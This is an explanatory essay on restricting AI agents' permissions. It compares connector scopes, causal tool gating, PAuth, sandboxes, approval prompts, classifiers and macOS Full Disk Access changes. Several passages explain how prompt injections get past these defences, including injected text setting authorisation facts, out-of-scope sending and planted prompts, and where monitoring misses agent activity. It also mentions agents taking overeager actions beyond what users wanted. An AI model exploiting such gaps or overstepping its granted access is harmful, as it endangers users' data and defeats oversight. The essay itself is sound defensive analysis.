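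Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to connectors, the built-in links from ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For each connector, they compared the scopes it requested with the smallest set that would support its advertised actions. Six connectors requested too much:

| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods under minimal scopes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
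| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

MiniScope reports that ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only the ability to read emails and events but requested permission to change and delete them. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because it doesn't depend on simulated users and any vendor could repeat the check before releasing a connector.

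The other comparisons are harder to interpret because they define the minimum as MiniScope's own output, so MiniScope always matches it. MiniScope's hierarchy also ranks scopes by the methods they allow, ignoring which objects they cover. For example, Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another for reading only public events. The public one allows more methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader, although it covers fewer events. For the invoice task, MiniScope could find the scope for reading invoices but could not restrict it to Arden Paper's 14 invoices.

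Zhu and colleagues did not test their system with attacks. They argue from its design that no call can exceed the granted scopes, but they exclude attacks that stay within those scopes. For example, if the user has permanently allowed the agent to send mail, an injected instruction to email a stranger needs no new permission.

### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Babu try to close that gap by withholding a dangerous tool from the model until the step that needs it. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, each tool's description lists the facts that must hold before its use, the facts it establishes, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. For instance, "send_email" is a high-risk tool that requires the fact "recipient_confirmed".

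At each step, the method works as follows:

1. It finds the cheapest chain of tools from the current facts to the goal. Every tool costs 1, plus a penalty λ times its risk, which is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high.
2. It takes the tools in that chain that can run now.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool remains, it offers the least risky one that can establish a missing authorisation, such as "confirm_recipient". If there isn't one, it stops and asks for help.

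With λ = 2, using a high-risk tool counts as eight extra steps, so the search selects a safe chain even if it is up to seven steps longer. The host blocks any tool that is not on the assistant's list, and "send_email" is not on the list while the assistant reads Arden Paper's email. A hidden instruction to send something therefore fails at that step, however persuasive it is.

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation for it, and each of these tasks had three versions of an injected instruction. The agent was a simple program that obeyed an injection whenever it could see the tool, which is a harder test than a model that sometimes refuses:

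| Tools the agent sees | Unauthorised risky tools shown per task | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that can run now | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tool on the shortest chain | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The low penalty caused false denials instead of leaks. The search still chose the short, risky chain, so the gate withheld the tool and the task stalled. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, gave the same result as the simple program: 25% without the gate and 0% with it at λ = 2. The gate increased the models' token use by about 17%.

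The uniform 25% depends heavily on the benchmark. It corresponds to the 20 of the 80 tasks in which Iyer and Babu had placed a risky shortcut, so a benchmark with more shortcuts would have produced a higher figure. They acknowledge this and say the most important missing evidence is tests on independent benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

The gate also depends on where authorisations come from. When injected text could itself set a fact such as "recipient_confirmed", successful injections returned to 25%. Iyer and Babu therefore require such facts to come from trusted steps, but they count "read_email" as one because they say it uses verified metadata and ignores the message's text. In their example, reading an email both shows the model the sender's words and sets "recipient_confirmed", which makes "send_email" available. Reading a message can establish who sent it, but not that the user wants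 to reply. They also let "read_email" supply the approval for deleting an email, which no metadata can show. And since the gate doesn't check arguments, an injection still in the model's context could make it send the reply to someone else.

### AgenTRIM and PAuth

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) also decides at each step which tools an agent may use. The system audits the agent's tools before deployment, then gives the agent only what each step needs. The paper describes permissions as a balancing problem, since too many help attackers and too few make tasks fail. Choosing the right tool doesn't restrict its arguments, so an agent given "transfer_money" at the right moment could still pay the wrong person.

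PAuth focuses on the arguments of a tool call, such as the amount of a transfer. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that OAuth grants permission for a kind of action, such as making transfers, when the user has asked for one particular transfer. Finer scopes don't solve this, because the amount may depend on data that nobody has looked up yet.

PAuth's answer is to express the permission as a formula. If an employee asks the assistant to pay invoice 417, the bank's server receives the text of her request and uses a model to derive the call it should expect:

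```
transfer(firm, arden_paper, get_invoice(417).amount)
```

Nobody has to know the amount at this point. When the document service returns €1,240.00, it signs a record of the value and how it was produced. The assistant passes this record to the bank but can't alter it. The bank accepts a transfer of €1,240.00 to Arden Paper and asks the employee about any other amount or recipient. The model that derives the formula sees only the employee's request, so text hidden in the invoice can't influence the policy.

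Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 hostile calls, which changed an argument, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted every task without extra approvals and blocked every hostile call. However, Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, on top of AgentDojo, and assumed that every request was unambiguous. A request such as "Sort out what we owe Arden Paper" doesn't meet that assumption, because no single formula captures it.

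The design also requires each service to have a model that can translate requests correctly. Each service receives the request, so the bank learns about the invoice. The signature shows where an amount came from but doesn't verify that it is right, so a fraudulent invoice that has entered the firm's records would produce a valid payment. PAuth also assumes that users review every request carefully before they submit it. It would have treated the planted prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise as the employee's own request.

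## What restriction costs in use

Suppose the firm's lawyer asks the assistant to find every contract with a late-payment clause, which lets a supplier charge interest on overdue bills. Of the 2,000 files in /srv/finance, 400 are contracts. Interface B can read any path in that directory, so it allows this task if the assistant can also list the files. Interface C provides only invoices, and interface D only 14 of them, so neither gives access to any of the contracts. Both have a false denial rate of 100% for this task, compared with zero for the invoice task.

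The firm can extend C by adding a "get_contract" tool. D is harder to extend. For Arden Paper's invoices, a program only had to look up the supplier's name before it issued the handles. To issue handles for the right contracts, it would have to read all 400 and recognise the clause in whatever words each supplier's lawyers had used, which is the assistant's job. The program would therefore have to issue handles for all 400 contracts. Handles work best when a supplier, date or number identifies the objects, and they restrict access much less when the assistant's task is to identify them.

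### The case for general tools

Programming assistants constantly run into this difficulty, because fixing a bug may require any file or command. Anthropic lets Claude Code use the files, shell and network of the user's machine because coding agents have "limited usefulness" without them. A reply in *Agentic Coding and Privacy*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, warns that blocking every command-line tool seriously reduces an agent's power. It explains that agents are most valuable when they combine information in ways the user didn't expect, often by running command-line tools on data already on the disk.

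With a shell, the assistant could also search all 400 contracts with one command for words such as "interest" and "overdue", convert scanned pages to text, and read only the promising passages. With B, it has to request each contract separately and read the full text, which comes to 4,000 pages if each contract has ten. NVIDIA's Red Team observes that agents increasingly write short scripts for a single job and then discard them; nobody can put such a script on an allowlist before the agent has written it.

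The access a task needs can also change during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in GitLab, but it may find that issue 745 depends on another issue that a good summary should also cover. A policy limited to issue 745 would stop the agent from reading the other issue. The host could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions for the second request, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned.

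Narrow tools also take work to write and maintain. Besides the 300 invoices and 400 contracts, /srv/finance holds 1,300 other files, such as delivery notes and letters. For each kind of file, a developer must write a lookup and a permission check and choose the fields before C can offer it. If the accounting software renames "status" to "payment_state", "get_invoice" may fail until a developer repairs it, whereas a model with a shell can look at the new format and adapt. Building tools around kinds of object takes less work than building them around questions, because a tool like "get_contract" would also help with next month's question about renewal dates, unlike "find_late_payment_clauses".

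The best argument for a general tool is that the firm can confine it from outside. A shell in a virtual machine, with /srv/finance mounted read-only and no network connection, can reach the same 2,000 files as B. This confinement doesn't rely on a path check that the firm wrote, and the assistant can run any script inside it. Anthropic points out that a tight boundary lets users supervise less. It also provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can work unattended, without approval for each action.

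### What the sandbox leaves open

A sandbox limits where an agent acts, but not which objects it touches there. Anthropic accepts that a misled Claude could still damage files in the workspace folder the user has mounted. The sandbox also doesn't stop the firm's assistant from reading a competitor's contract while it looks for Arden Paper's unpaid invoices. Mounting only the 14 invoices would prevent this, but a program would have to select them first, as it does for D.

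Mounts also control access only to whole files. They can't withhold a supplier's hidden instructions while showing the amount due, or allow one new line in approvals.csv while blocking changes to the old ones. The server behind "approve_invoice" can enforce such rules, but the operating system only checks whether a program is allowed to change the file.

The four interfaces compare as follows, with A running outside any sandbox:

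| Interface | Reach | Work to build | Tasks refused | Harm if misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shell with the employee's rights | 12,000 files, which it can also change or delete | almost none | neither | exposes payroll, destroys records |
| B: paths in /srv/finance | 2,000 files, read-only | a path check and a way to list files | neither | exposes contracts and all suppliers' prices |
| C: invoice objects | 300 invoices | a lookup, permission checks and a choice of fields for each kind of object | contract search | exposes other suppliers' prices |
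| D: handles for one task | 14 invoices | C's work, plus a program that selects the objects | contract search | gives a wrong answer about the 14 |

The best choice depends on the task. B's over-privilege is 99.3% for the invoice task but 80% for the contract search, because the search needs 400 of the 2,000 files. If the firm added contracts to C, over-privilege for the search would fall to 43%, since the 300 invoices would be the only unneeded files. This reduction may not justify the work if the lawyer needs such a search once a year.

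The firm could use different interfaces for different tasks, answering suppliers' emails through D and searching contracts with a sandboxed shell that has no access to email and reports only to the lawyer. A hidden instruction in a contract could then make the assistant produce a wrong list of clauses, but couldn't make it send the contracts to a stranger. General tools are easiest to justify for work like searching contracts, where the assistant has to read widely but doesn't need to change records or contact outsiders. Restriction can also make an assistant more useful by making its owners willing to use it. Anthropic notes that firms can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to a live system.

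### Approval prompts

A firm could keep the general tool and have a person approve each risky step. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks.

Users approved about 93% of prompts, but that doesn't prove they were careless. If 99 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. The figure would be worrying if users approved dangerous requests as readily as harmless ones, but Anthropic doesn't report how many approved actions were dangerous or whether users were right to refuse the other 7%. The evidence for fatigue is Anthropic's report, given without numbers, that users paid less attention as prompts accumulated. Its February exercise, in which an employee started Claude Code with a planted prompt, shows that a user can be deceived,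 but it didn't test whether users become less attentive after many prompts.

Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, inside which Claude Code rarely has to ask for permission. Prompts fell by 84%, so a user who previously saw 100 would see 16. This is good evidence that a boundary can replace many interruptions, but it doesn't show that users read the remaining prompts more carefully or that fewer attacks succeeded, since a program that never asked for permission would cut prompts by 100%. Both figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and concern programmers, who can judge a shell command better than most people.

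Anthropic's usage data indicates that experienced users let Claude Code act without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often. They watch for the agent going off course instead of judging each step. This is a sensible use of attention, but it fails if a harmful step finishes before the user notices, and it gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

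A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, can take over some of the approvals, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic, this classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager ones, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. If 10 of 10,000 commands were overeager, it would stop about eight of them along with about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six refusals would be mistakes. That is still far fewer interruptions than asking about every command, but one or two overeager commands would get through. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

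Organisations disagree about how much human approval they can sustain. At an event in Washington on 21 October, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection argued that a person must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep someone involved at every step. He preferred minimal permissions and continuous monitoring, with AI agents reporting back to employees.

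Narrow permissions make Phogat's position more practical because they leave people fewer decisions to make. NVIDIA's Red Team also relies on this. It warns that repeated requests lead people to approve without looking, yet it requires fresh approval for every action that would break the sandbox's limits. That requirement is compatible with the warning only if such actions are rare, so the team also recommends precise allowlists for routine operations and treats manual approval as an infrequent fallback.

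The person approving an action also has to understand it. Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to judge a "find" command that deletes files, so Claude Cowork has a fixed boundary set by the virtual machine. A narrow tool such as "approve_invoice" avoids the problem because an accountant can judge what it would do.

### Isolation and security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for suspicious behaviour. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that contains Claude also keeps EDR out, so all the work inside it looks like a single opaque process.

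Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software might raise an alarm if a program on an ordinary computer opened 2,000 finance files in ten minutes, but it may detect nothing unusual if the assistant does the same inside a virtual machine during the contract search. To address this, Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A firm that needs to stop a leak in progress would have to monitor activity inside the virtual machine or on the route to its files.

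A mapped interface can make an assistant's actions easier to review, because its server receives meaningful operations that it can log. A log entry recording that the assistant read invoice 503 during a task about Arden Paper is easier to interpret than a 40-line script. But the server has to record the task and the caller as well as the invoice number, or the entry will look like ordinary work.

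Isolation also made Cowork less reliable at first. Anthropic ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure during startup made the product unusable. It then moved the loop that runs the model outside the machine and kept running code inside, so Claude can now help a user find out why the machine failed. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the machine still enforces file and network limits on the code it runs.

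### Home-built checks

In Anthropic's experience, general tools also have a security advantage. The long-established components in its products held up, including the hypervisors that run its virtual machines, gVisor, which isolates containers, and seccomp, a Linux filter for system calls. The proxy that Anthropic wrote to enforce Cowork's domain allowlist failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to the established components having survived years of attacks by well-resourced adversaries, far more than anything a company builds for itself.

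C and D consist largely of new code, while a sandboxed shell needs very little. If the firm's developers are inexperienced, a read-only mount may protect the files better than a mapping layer with a bug in its lookup, even though the mapping layer is meant to expose fewer files.

This comparison comes from one company, and a component that has held up so far may still have undiscovered flaws. The components also do different jobs. A hypervisor keeps programs inside a virtual machine, while Cowork's proxy had to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable requests to an approved domain. No standard component comes with a rule for which of the firm's employees may read invoice 418, so somebody has to write one. The firm can keep the code for that rule short and limit the server's account to the invoice directory.

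### Exceptions that outlast their purpose

When a narrow rule gets in the way, people often replace it with a broad one. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), a guide to privacy controls on the Mac, says that if an app has trouble reaching a folder, it is "usually simplest" to give the app Full Disk Access. This permission removes most limits on which of the user's files the app can read. The guide warns that this habit can leave many apps with access they don't need, and advises users to review periodically which apps have it.

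The list doesn't show every permission, such as the access a Mac app gets to a folder when the user selects it in a file dialog. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, Tsai cites a finding by Oakley, another Mac writer, that this access lasts until the user resets the Mac's privacy permissions and restarts. Tsai had assumed that it ended when the app closed.

The firm could make a similar mistake with the contract search. If it adds "get_contract" to C for the lawyer and leaves it there, the assistant will still be able to read contracts next month while it answers a supplier's email. Nobody will complain, because an unnecessary permission doesn't stop any work. If the firm tied the tool to the lawyer's task, access would end automatically with the task, but the assistant would have to refuse her if she returned with another question the next day. She could ask for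 access again, and for contracts that small inconvenience is probably worth it.

### Apple's change to Full Disk Access

Apple took up the problem of broad exceptions in autumn 2026. Full Disk Access exists for programs such as backup software that need to copy everything. Full Disk Access covers data from Mail, Messages and Safari as well as Time Machine backups, while the narrower Files & Folders setting covers locations such as Desktop and Documents (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). The user has to turn on Full Disk Access because an app can't grant it to itself.

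AI agents often ask for Full Disk Access because it lets them do more kinds of work. Lung (2026), in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*, reports that ChatGPT's Mac app added an optional feature in August for reading and sending text messages, and that the feature requires Full Disk Access. A user who wants help with her messages must also expose her email and browsing history. Some of this excess access comes from the permissions a platform offers, and an app's developer can't remove it by asking for less.

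On 2 October, Apple announced that users would have to take "very explicit" action to grant Full Disk Access, without specifying how or when. Apple didn't name Meta's Muse agent, but the announcement followed a dispute about it. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, the columnist Jason Aten found that Muse could access his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in. If Meta is right, Aten granted the access without realising it, which is the kind of misunderstanding Apple wants to prevent.

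The details came on 16 November with the second test version of macOS 27.3, and *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure. When a user adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders", which leaves the rest of her data protected. To give the app full access, she has to select "Bypass System Protections", click a red "OK" button for each type of data, turn on the permission, enter her password and confirm the change. Makers of backup software can apply for an exemption that keeps the earlier procedure.

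This procedure asks the user to decide once for each app, which is better than prompting her for every command because she is less likely to start approving requests without thinking. The default also now favours the narrower choice. But the procedure doesn't limit what an agent does inside the folders she selects. If a folder holds both invoices and contracts, the agent can read both, and a hidden instruction in one file can still affect what it does with the others.

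Granting narrow access is also harder than it should be. Tsai, who develops Mac software, complains that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has selected, so it has to send the user to the settings with written instructions. If the user misses a folder, the app may fail for no obvious reason, and granting full access will look like the quickest fix. He also wants a read-only option, so that apps that only need to read files can't damage them. Apple may have since addressed the first complaint. Pandey (2026) reported on 4 December in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that a feature called Private Folders lets apps request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access.

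Critics also object to the warnings. In *macOS 27.3*, the German technology site ifun reports developer Wojciech Kulik's criticism of a related permission that lets apps control other apps. Granting it takes nine clicks, and the screens mention banking and health websites alongside the app's actual rights. Kulik thinks this confuses what the permission grants with what a malicious app might do, and he would prefer finer permissions to more warnings. Early testers quoted in Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) dislike a menu-bar reminder that they can't dismiss, which appears even for window managers they have already approved. People will probably stop paying attention to a reminder that is always visible during ordinary work, as they do with a prompt they always approve.

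Some reactions were more favorable. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, was relieved, and John Gruber, another writer on Apple quoted by Tsai, thinks the changes give users more control. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third test version made permissions slightly easier to grant by listing apps that had recently asked for them. It also reports that Apple was expected to release the final version in December.

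The new procedure applies only to new requests. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* points out that apps with Full Disk Access will keep it, so users have to review their earlier decisions themselves. If someone gave ChatGPT full access in August to help with her text messages, it will still have access to the rest of her files after the update unless she remembers to turn the permission off.
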